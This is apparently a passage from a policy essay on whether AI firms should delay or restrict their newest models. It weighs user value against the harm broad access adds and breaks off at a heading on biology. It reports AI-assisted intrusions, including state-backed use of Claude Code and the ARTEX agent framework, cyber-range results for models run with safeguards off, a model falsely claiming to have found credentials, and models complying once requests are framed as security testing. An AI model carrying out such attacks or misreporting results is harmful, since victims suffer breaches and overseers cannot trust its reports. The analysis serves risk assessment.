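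Each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%. A job that took an hour with one model would take about 55 minutes with a model a year newer. If progress were smooth, a three-month delay would add a little over a minute to each hour of such work.

In an earlier experiment, Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators models of different sizes. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, the translators worked 12.3% faster, got higher grades and earned 16.1% more per minute. Less skilled translators gained much more than skilled ones. If the same is true in other work, people with the least training could lose the most when better models are withheld, and they are also unlikely to be on a list of approved users.

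Progress is also uneven. Demirer and colleagues looked separately at developers who started using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on their output fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 was released in November 2025. Early users of GitHub's 2022 autocomplete tool, whose underlying model did not change, showed no such rise. This suggests that the better model mattered more than practice with the tool.

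These developers would therefore have lost little from a delay to Opus 4.1 and much more from a delay to Opus 4.5. But the data covers only about a month after Opus 4.5, and it counts commits, which are much easier to increase than finished software.

The two sets of results differ on where newer models help most. Merali found larger gains on analytical tasks than on agentic ones, where the model carries out a series of steps with other tools. Demirer and colleagues cite research on the code editor Cursor, where weekly messages to AI agents rose by 44% after the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, mostly for more complex tasks. This may be because agents had only just become good enough for difficult jobs, so an experiment with earlier models would have missed most of the gain.

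### Do users choose the newest model?

People's choices could show how much they value the newest model, but companies usually sell it together with other features. ChatGPT's $20-a-month Plus plan, for example, also includes personal agents, called dots, that watch for changes in email and calendars and do tasks on the web.

Research can have the same problem. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between ways of using ChatGPT. The free plan had an older model and restricted access at busy times, while the $20 plan had the latest model, unlimited access and early use of new features. Someone who chose the paid plan might have wanted any of these benefits.

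Adoption of coding agents suggests that features can matter as much as the model. In data collected by Demirer and colleagues, the number of developers starting to use Codex jumped when OpenAI gave it internet access in June 2025, then stayed roughly level through the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But adoption of Claude Code rose sharply around the release of Opus 4.

The survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI. People who used several tools did not value AI significantly more than people who used one, perhaps because the tools are close substitutes for most purposes. Subscribers' median value was only $2.90 a month higher than that of similar non-subscribers, but this understates what subscribers get from the tools, because giving up a paid subscription would also save them the fee.

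Price is another reason for users not to insist on the flagship. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol. Denar's *„ChatGPT“ го користат повеќе од 1,2 милијарди луѓе неделно* reports that the company presented it as almost as effective as Astra at a fifth of the price. That was a sales claim, but the November index scores for its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, also suggested that someone who waited eleven weeks after the original Astra's launch could get similar general ability for much less money.

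### What a delay costs

Suppose a user gets $200 a year of value from last year's model and would get $230 from this year's. If the company holds the new model back for a year, the user loses only the $30 difference, because last year's model is still available. The loss is proportional to the length of the delay, so a three-month delay costs the user $7.50.

A company that delayed every new model by three months would impose that $7.50 loss every year, as long as each year's model added another $30. The loss would stay small because the public would never be more than three months behind the frontier. If the company let the public fall five years behind, the same user would lose $150 a year.

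Some users may have much more at stake than the average suggests. A laboratory might need a model to design a certain kind of experiment. If last year's model gets the design wrong, it is worth nothing for this purpose. If this year's model gets it right and is worth $50,000 a year to the laboratory, a one-year wait loses the laboratory the full $50,000. In a group with 999 other users who each lose $30, the laboratory would account for more than 60% of the total loss. The average loss would be about $80, even though the typical user would hardly notice the delay.

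These numbers are invented, but the surveys allow a rough check. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the mean value of AI tools rose by $26.50 a month, or $318 a year. If better models caused all of that rise, the average user in March 2026 would have got nearly four-fifths of the value from the previous summer's models. The median user would have got less than a third of the value from those older models, a gap of only about $8 a month.

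Better models were probably not the only cause, since people also learned new uses and companies added features. The trend had changed by July 2026, when Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* put the national total at $183 billion. The gain since March came from additional users, while the average value per user fell slightly, even though developers had released stronger models in the meantime. New users may value AI less than early ones did, which would pull down the average even if existing users were getting more from it.

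Delaying the release of a company's strongest model can also hurt people who would never pay for it. Companies use what they learn from their largest models to build cheaper ones, so the delay may also hold up the model that free users get. A company could avoid this by releasing the cheaper model on schedule while restricting the strongest one, provided the cheaper one is safe enough.

### Where the gap could be large

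The newest model is most valuable when the older one fails at something important. An older model may be adequate for explaining a common illness or drafting a letter but useless for a proof with one difficult step, because a proof that is almost right does not establish the result. In medicine, a stronger model might recognise a rare disease or suggest a drug that an older one would miss, which could help that patient far more than saving time would.

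Large research gains are a strong reason for some people to have the newest model, but a weaker reason to give it to everyone, because patients can take a new drug without using the AI system that helped find it. Nobody knows in advance how many more discoveries broad access would add.

Software security differs because the usefulness of a defender's model depends on which models attackers have. A model that finds most flaws in a program is less useful if attackers have one that finds the rest. Some developers therefore offer security models to vetted defenders first.

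Even a small difference in ability can also hurt users whose competitors have the better model. If everyone waits three months for a model that makes translators faster, each translator loses a little time. But if large agencies get it immediately and only freelancers wait those three months, the freelancers may also lose customers. The $30 calculation leaves out this loss because it assumes that one user's gain does not depend on who else has the model.

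None of these studies measures the extra value of the newest model in ordinary life. Merali measured time on set tasks, which leaves out jobs people attempt only once a model can do them. In the consumer surplus surveys, people considered giving up every AI tool at once. To measure the newest model's extra value, researchers could randomly give some people that model and others its predecessor, with the same features and limits, then track what they produce and how they fare over several months.

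They could also find out what the difference is worth in money. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people bid for weekly subscriptions to four AI assistants after talking to each one. A participant who bid at least the cost of providing the service could buy it at that cost, so nobody could gain by bidding more or less than they thought it was worth. The difference between bids for two successive models would show what the upgrade is worth to those users, but not how much it benefits or harms anyone else.

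## Are today's systems basic tools, far from superintelligence?

Even a short delay costs the public something, so a company needs a reason to impose one. Many people doubt that any company has a good reason yet. They regard today's models as tools with obvious limits and think the frightening scenarios concern a different kind of system, which nobody has built. In steps, the argument goes:

1. Today's AI systems are limited tools, far from superintelligence.
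2. A limited tool can do only limited harm, which people can put right afterwards.
3. So it is safe enough to give everyone access now.
4. Superintelligence would need special rules, but that is a separate problem for later.

Hardly anyone defends all four steps in this form, but several well-known positions supply parts of it.

### OpenAI's two sets of rules

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known version of the last two steps in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). For the strongest future systems, they wanted something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They thought companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. They thought the risks of existing systems were "commensurate with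 other Internet technologies". But they wanted governments and companies to start preparing for superintelligence at once.

OpenAI again distinguished current AI from superintelligence in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). It said AI at around the level of November 2025 "should diffuse everywhere", with few new rules for most developers and open-source models. It said superintelligence might develop too quickly for ordinary regulation to work, so governments would have to coordinate more closely, and nobody should deploy such a system without being able to align and control it. OpenAI thought its current systems were closer to 80% than to 20% of the way to an AI researcher, and did not call them basic.

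Both documents approve of "today's" AI, but the systems that word describes become more capable each year. In May 2023, the strongest public model was GPT-4. By December 2026, "today's" AI would include GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI itself rates "Critical" for cybersecurity. Neither document specifies a threshold, so a reader could keep applying the lenient rules to each new model without anyone having decided that they should.

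### Normal technology and dead ends

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the title phrase to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they stress that normal does not mean mundane or predictable, although they are often read as saying that AI is weak. Narayanan restated the view in July 2026, in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. He expects AI to transform intellectual work as earlier machines transformed physical work, but over decades, because many bottlenecks stand between a more capable model and its effects, good or bad.

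Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, comes closer to holding the whole argument. He told a Paris audience in September 2026 that large language models are "very limited" and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). The Decoder's *The case against predicting tokens to build AGI* reports his reasons from an earlier debate. He argued that language models learn by predicting the next piece of text from a finite list, but the physical world is continuous, and nobody can list everything that might happen next in it. He added that a small child learns how objects behave within months, while a language model trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes still struggles with basic physics. In the same debate he played down existential risk and called for open systems rather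 than reliance on a few closed platforms. He may be right, but he has a stake in the answer because he now runs AMI Labs and promotes a rival design.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects mainly to how people measure AI. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus define general intelligence as robust, flexible competence across many environments, and argue that high scores on fixed tests do not establish it. Someone could accept this argument and still want strict limits on who uses a model, because the definition does not concern harm.

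These writers disagree about how today's systems are limited. The first step of the argument combines the separate claims that the systems are weak, that they cannot act independently, and that superintelligence is years away. A highly capable system might do nothing until someone gives it a task, a weak one might run unattended for days, and either could exist long before superintelligence or shortly before it.

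### Are the systems weak?

The most widely used measure of general progress is METR's time horizon. METR gives models a set of software tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the time people needed to each model's chance of success, and reads off the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists these results:

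| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain. METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't to locate the model's limit, and Opus 4.6 solved several of the hardest. METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours, and some forecasters worried that it had "broken" the graph. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it had done so only at a 50% success rate, and that the existing tasks would still have been hard enough at 80% or 95%.

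Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to test whether tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder. Extending a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The jump from GPT-4 to o1 falls largely within the 2-to-30-minute range, so it was probably less impressive than it looked. The later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours is above that range, so the same doubt does not apply.

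The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score all of them, none involves working with or against other agents, and mistakes carry a penalty in only a few. He also thinks METR timed too few people and recruited too many of them from its own network. METR has acknowledged the problems with the tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, tries to address them. It examined public models on work relevant to AI research, adding much longer tasks and some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), ability on some tasks kept growing exponentially, but models did worse where quality is hard to check. When METR asked models to design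 new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The difference probably comes from how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a computer can immediately check whether an answer is right, as in mathematics and much of programming. It works less well for choosing a research direction, where the results may take a year and experts may still disagree about them.

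### The Riemann hypothesis

The most striking evidence against the claim that today's systems are basic tools comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with an unreleased version of Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, instead of a conventional paper.

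Lean accepts each step of a proof only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so readers do not have to trust the author, whether human or machine. People still have to check that the final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof assumes nothing it should have proved. The organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof the next day.

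Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers ran several independent checking programs on the proof. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false result. The volunteers worked from a stripped-down copy of the proof so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors.

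A physics student attracted a large following online by claiming to have found a fatal flaw in a proof. Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that, according to experts, the proof has held up. It could now be wrong only if every program used to check it had an unnoticed bug.

The certificate covers the original hypothesis but not the generalised version that Alpöge says he has also proved. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but only after it has appeared in an eligible publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Nobody, including Alpöge, fully understands the argument yet. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told reporters that "we don't even know why the theorem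 is true" (translated from Tesla Mag's *La superintelligence arrive*, 2026).

Claude also did not work alone. According to the account reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge set out to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler problem and guided the model to the right setting. Claude then made advances beyond Alpöge's own command of the mathematics. The mathematician Steven Strogatz called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*. An amateur using the same model might have made no progress, but nobody has tested this.

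Elon Musk said the proof showed superintelligence had arrived. LeCun answered that AI still cannot drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours, or match an eight-year-old at physical tasks. One reader objected that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. The exchange appears in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). LeCun's examples are a good argument against Musk's claim, since superintelligence means surpassing people in virtually every intellectual field. But they only show that the systems are weak at driving and physical tasks, which is a poor reason to call them weak in general.

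The public cannot use the version of Claude that worked on the proof, so there is some room, though probably not much, to defend the first claim for public models. On the Fermat proof, a team of agents running Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, was much faster than an earlier unreleased model. It is no longer fair to call the best public models weak at mathematics or programming, though it may still be fair for work that depends on judgment or handling physical things.

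### Can they act on their own?

People who call AI a tool often mean that it has no aims of its own. This makes little difference to misuse, because the user supplies the aim. The risk of misuse depends more on how much of the work the system can do without help and how often it gets that work right.

AI models appear much less capable in evidence from inside AI companies than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses what OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI to estimate the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. His estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. He had adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

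Some of that gap comes from METR's human testers, who were skilled but often new to the particular software. A company's own engineer might do the same job in a tenth of the time. Naam's gap is larger than tenfold, though, and real requests are also less clear than test questions.

Reliability also falls quickly as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work. If it finishes tasks of length *h* half the time, its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is

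P(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

With *h* at 16 hours, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, 95% on tasks of 71 minutes, and 99% on tasks of 14 minutes. The 80% figure is close to METR's result for Mythos Preview, which was about four hours. The same model can therefore seem highly capable or unreliable, depending on how often the user can tolerate a failure.

An attacker may be able to try many times. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of working, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. Low reliability therefore protects people well against attacks that are expensive or expose the attacker when they fail, but poorly against attacks that can be repeated cheaply and unseen. Failures are a bigger problem for an honest business, which has to find and repair them. Time horizons measured at 80% or 99% reliability are a sensible guide to how useful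 an agent will be at work, but they can understate how dangerous it is.

Agents have done less well at improving AI by themselves. In a test described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR had six models work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, at an estimated labour cost of $2,500 for each further 1%. Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gained about 1.5% and 1%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Developers have since released stronger models, and the contest was a hard test because volunteers had already made so many of the easy gains.

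There is a good case that AI systems still need supervision for most long jobs, but a much weaker one that they cannot act without it. Unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

### Is superintelligence years away?

Nobody has shown that a superintelligence exists. Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, reports that even the companies' internal models have not reached superintelligence. People agree on very little beyond this.

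Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, argues from the Riemann proof that superintelligence is close. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports his reasoning that AI has now solved a problem harder than any in AI research, so it must be intelligent enough to automate that research and will then improve itself. Wang assumes that difficulty can be measured on a single scale. The METR update suggests otherwise, since models that do extraordinary mathematics could not design one useful test of AI. Companies may find a way to train that kind of judgment too.

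A second METR investigation gives more direct evidence. METR staff spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI to build AI, and estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers still control the process and that most of the benefit comes from using models as research assistants. Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Even if they are right, the company's overall pace only about doubled, which suggests that other parts of the work limited progress.

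Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR thinks AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration but do not settle how much AI contributed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but its estimate of the total speed-up ranges from 1.3 to 3 times.

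Even so, how many years away superintelligence is depends on the pace of progress. If it were ten years away at the old speed and nothing else changed, it would be about five years away at 1.9 times that speed, and three to eight years away across METR's range. It would arrive sooner if the pace kept rising, but could take much longer if the measured gains did not carry over to judgment.

Whether AI progress looks ahead of or behind a forecast can depend on what is measured. In 2025 the leaders of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly surpasses people. Naam finds that it overestimated the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds progress several months ahead of the scenario, and says a simple extrapolation puts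 fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. Naam measures how long AI works without help, while Mowshowitz measures how fast people and AI make progress together. A research team can speed up a lot even if its agents seldom finish a long job alone.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that change could come suddenly. His evidence involves log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

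log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A lower score means better prediction. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Pachocki says that OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved math problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began once the score reached about 0.76. He thinks a similar jump is plausible in AI research, and expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores of 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be.

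Mowshowitz accepts that such a jump is possible but doubts that this measure alone explains it. The score covers only the first stage of training, and it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. One sudden improvement in mathematics is also weak evidence that another will happen elsewhere. Still, Pachocki's account fits poorly with OpenAI's view that powerful AI will arrive gradually. The index scores might rise smoothly while a particular ability appears suddenly.

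Forecasters have recently made mistakes in both directions. In November 2025 OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of caution about advanced AI, a week before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved, forecasters still expected that to happen in 2035. A METR-affiliated forecast of how much AI would speed up research this year was also too low. However, people who expected agents to be doing months of work unaided by now were badly wrong. Alex Turner, formerly a researcher at Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. LeCun thinks today's methods will never produce it. Informed people disagree so widely that "years away", though a reasonable guess, is a poor basis for a policy that would be hard to reverse.

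### Limited in general, dangerous in one field

The second step of the argument would fail even if all three claims about today's systems were true, because a system's danger depends on what it can do in its strongest harmful field, not on how many things it can do. A program that could only find exploitable flaws in banking software would not be a general intelligence, but giving it to everyone would still be reckless unless the banks had repaired the flaws first.

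Today's systems are better at some tasks than others. Training works best where a computer can check success, as it can for many computer security tasks, because an attempt to break into a test system either works or fails. Marcus cites this unevenness in denying that a model is generally intelligent, but it may also make the model better at attacking computers than its overall ability suggests. Biology is different because laboratory results take much longer to check, though a model could still help with the reading and planning.

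Yudkowsky compares the Riemann proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. The uranium is not yet suitable for a weapon, but the same process can enrich it further. He worries that the methods behind the proof will generalise to anything people can reliably test, including improvements to AI. The analogy assumes that training can continue in the same direction without running into a new obstacle, which LeCun and Marcus would deny.

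Narayanan's bottlenecks are the best remaining defence of the second step. If a hospital takes ten years to make good use of a new technology, perhaps criminals and terrorists will be slow too. Some will be, especially where an attack needs money, equipment or many people working together. But a hospital is slow partly because it has to protect patients, train its staff and answer to regulators, and a thief doesn't have to do any of these things. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the related objection that even if effects arrive gradually at first, it does not follow that the technology is like earlier ones.

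Limited harm is not always correctable either. Nobody can retrieve stolen medical records, however simple the program that helped to steal them.

### What is left of the argument

A more modest version of this claim is sound. Most of what people do with AI, such as drafting, translating or looking things up, uses abilities that add little to anyone's power to cause serious harm. A model that is not dangerous in any field doesn't need to be restricted to vetted users merely because it is new or clever, and a homework assistant shouldn't be regulated as if it were superintelligent. OpenAI was right about this in 2023, and much of what people can download today is probably still not dangerous in any field.

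This version of the argument requires someone to examine each dangerous field separately, which the original would have made unnecessary. It also can't justify releasing the next model before that model has been examined. Even if LeCun is right that language models will never reach human-like intelligence, a company would still have to find out what damage its latest model could do to a power grid.

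OpenAI's two sets of rules also leave out the systems that companies are now struggling with. Mills's sources describe unreleased models that fall short of superintelligence but are far more powerful than anything on sale. They say many employees no longer think these models can be released safely. The 2023 scheme would treat such a model like ordinary software until it crossed a threshold that nobody has located. OpenAI already behaves differently. It scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra and put extra safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra without claiming that either was a superintelligence.

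## How much harm does broad access add?

A model can be dangerous and still add little harm if the people who would misuse it can already do the same damage in other ways. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds. They were writing about open weights, but the same test applies to a hosted model. At the time, they found too little research on misuse to assess the marginal risk for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

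### Working out the extra harm

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps for assessing how much risk a model adds. An analyst specifies the threat, assesses the risk and the defences that exist without the model, gathers evidence of the added risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainty. For a hosted model, the analyst must also account for what the developer's safeguards block.

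The calculation can be written simply:

extra harm = (*N*₁ × *p*₁ − *N*₀ × *p*₀) × *L*

*N* is the number of attempts in a year, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *L* is the average damage from a success. The subscript 0 means without the release, and 1 means with it. Suppose 1,000 people a year try a fraud that works 2% of the time and costs each victim $5,000. If a new model raises the success rate to 3% and leads another 500 people to try, the number of victims rises from 20 to 45, and the release adds $125,000 of harm. Safeguards reduce *p*₁, while better defences can reduce every term.

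A model can therefore add harm without teaching anyone a new technique, simply by making attempts cheaper and more frequent.

How much harm broad access adds also depends on the attacker. A model that is useless to a lone teenager might save a state laboratory a year of work, or it might help the teenager and be useless to the laboratory. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or inconsistent, and proposes describing each attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

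Choosing the baseline is difficult. Tse and colleagues accept that an open model adds little risk if it only copies abilities that people can already get cheaply and easily, but they note that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines. The baseline also changes as new models are released. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5% over the one before, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, even though the total risk has grown by 63%. Comparing each model with what was available on a fixed earlier date, as well as with its latest rival, would show that growth.

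### Cyberattacks in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has the longest public series of results on cyberattacks. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

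By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts. That version was also the first to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

In December AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which gives results from a harder test, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The table combines these results with the run counts in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

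| Published | Test | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
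| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a hardened cyber range, and the Astra models solved it the first time the institute used it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, down from $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI also estimates how quickly this ability is growing, using a time horizon like METR's but for cyber tasks and at an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this horizon was doubling every eight months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. In a year, the horizon would grow to about 2.8 times its length at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted,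 but AISI could not tell by how much. Its test set had only six tasks of eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

All of these results come from tests of the models' ability, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Zero Energy was also easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI turned off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and some standard Windows protections were off. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies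 Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Other features of the test probably held the models back. They might have done better with larger budgets, better supporting software or a skilled person steering them, and AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported.

The security firm Irregular, an outside tester, found a more uneven improvement. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On avoiding detection it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model, so organisations that watch their networks closely may still have a good chance of catching an attack that uses it. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although it did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

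These scores overstate what a member of the public can do with the hosted models. OpenAI notes that its published results for Astra's ability to attack software reflect the access given to vetted users, not the default version. To estimate how much risk broad access adds, a tester would also need results for the public version, including results from determined attempts to get around its restrictions.

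### Cyberattacks in the world

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. It estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found login details that did not work. This was a record of actual harm, though outsiders had to rely largely on Anthropic's account. State-backed groups broke into networks long before they had AI, so the harm AI added was whatever the same number of people could not have done without it.

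A year later, attackers had a tool for this kind of work that anyone could download. A Chinese engineer published ARTEX in July 2026 for authorised security testing. The user sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Microsoft's finding that state-backed and criminal groups were using it by November. In one campaign, a group went from choosing targets to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) summarises an FBI notice that describes attacks on organisations in finance, energy, healthcare and other sectors since at least August.

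Microsoft found that ARTEX used no new techniques. In the formula, it mainly raises *N*, the number of attempts. It may also bring in new attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* cites a Cloud Security Alliance report that the tool had let criminals with few resources carry out complex attacks.

Governments have been among the victims of AI-assisted attacks. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports that the European Commission shut down several applications after an attack first detected on 22 October, and had restored most of them by 19 November. Another attack forced some of the British welfare and pensions department's services offline. Canada discovered a breach of its export-permit system on 25 November and restored the system three days later, but did not say whether the attackers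 had taken any information. According to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026), the EU's cybersecurity service reportedly found that the Commission's attackers had used ARTEX.

These incidents are evidence of harm, but they do not show how much of it AI added. The Canadian government said that many of the techniques and weaknesses were already well known, and that AI helped attackers find and use them faster. To measure the added harm, investigators would need to know which attacks would have failed, or never started, without AI.

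The choice of model matters too. ARTEX has no model of its own, and users can connect it to Claude, GPT or several Chinese models. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), a partisan article that quotes the FBI notice, reports that Chinese models were the most common on attackers' own machines. DeepSeek's Flash models were used most because they were capable and cheap, and had no observable guardrails when users presented the work as security testing.

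If the FBI is right, withholding the newest American models would have prevented few of these attacks. But the same evidence suggests that publishing stronger models later could be dangerous, because attackers already do damage with models well behind the frontier. Open models have also been catching up with earlier closed ones. On The Last Ones, AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. With a similar delay, downloadable models would match GPT-6 Astra's abilities by about April 2027, though nobody knows whether the gap will stay the same.

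### Biology and the beginner

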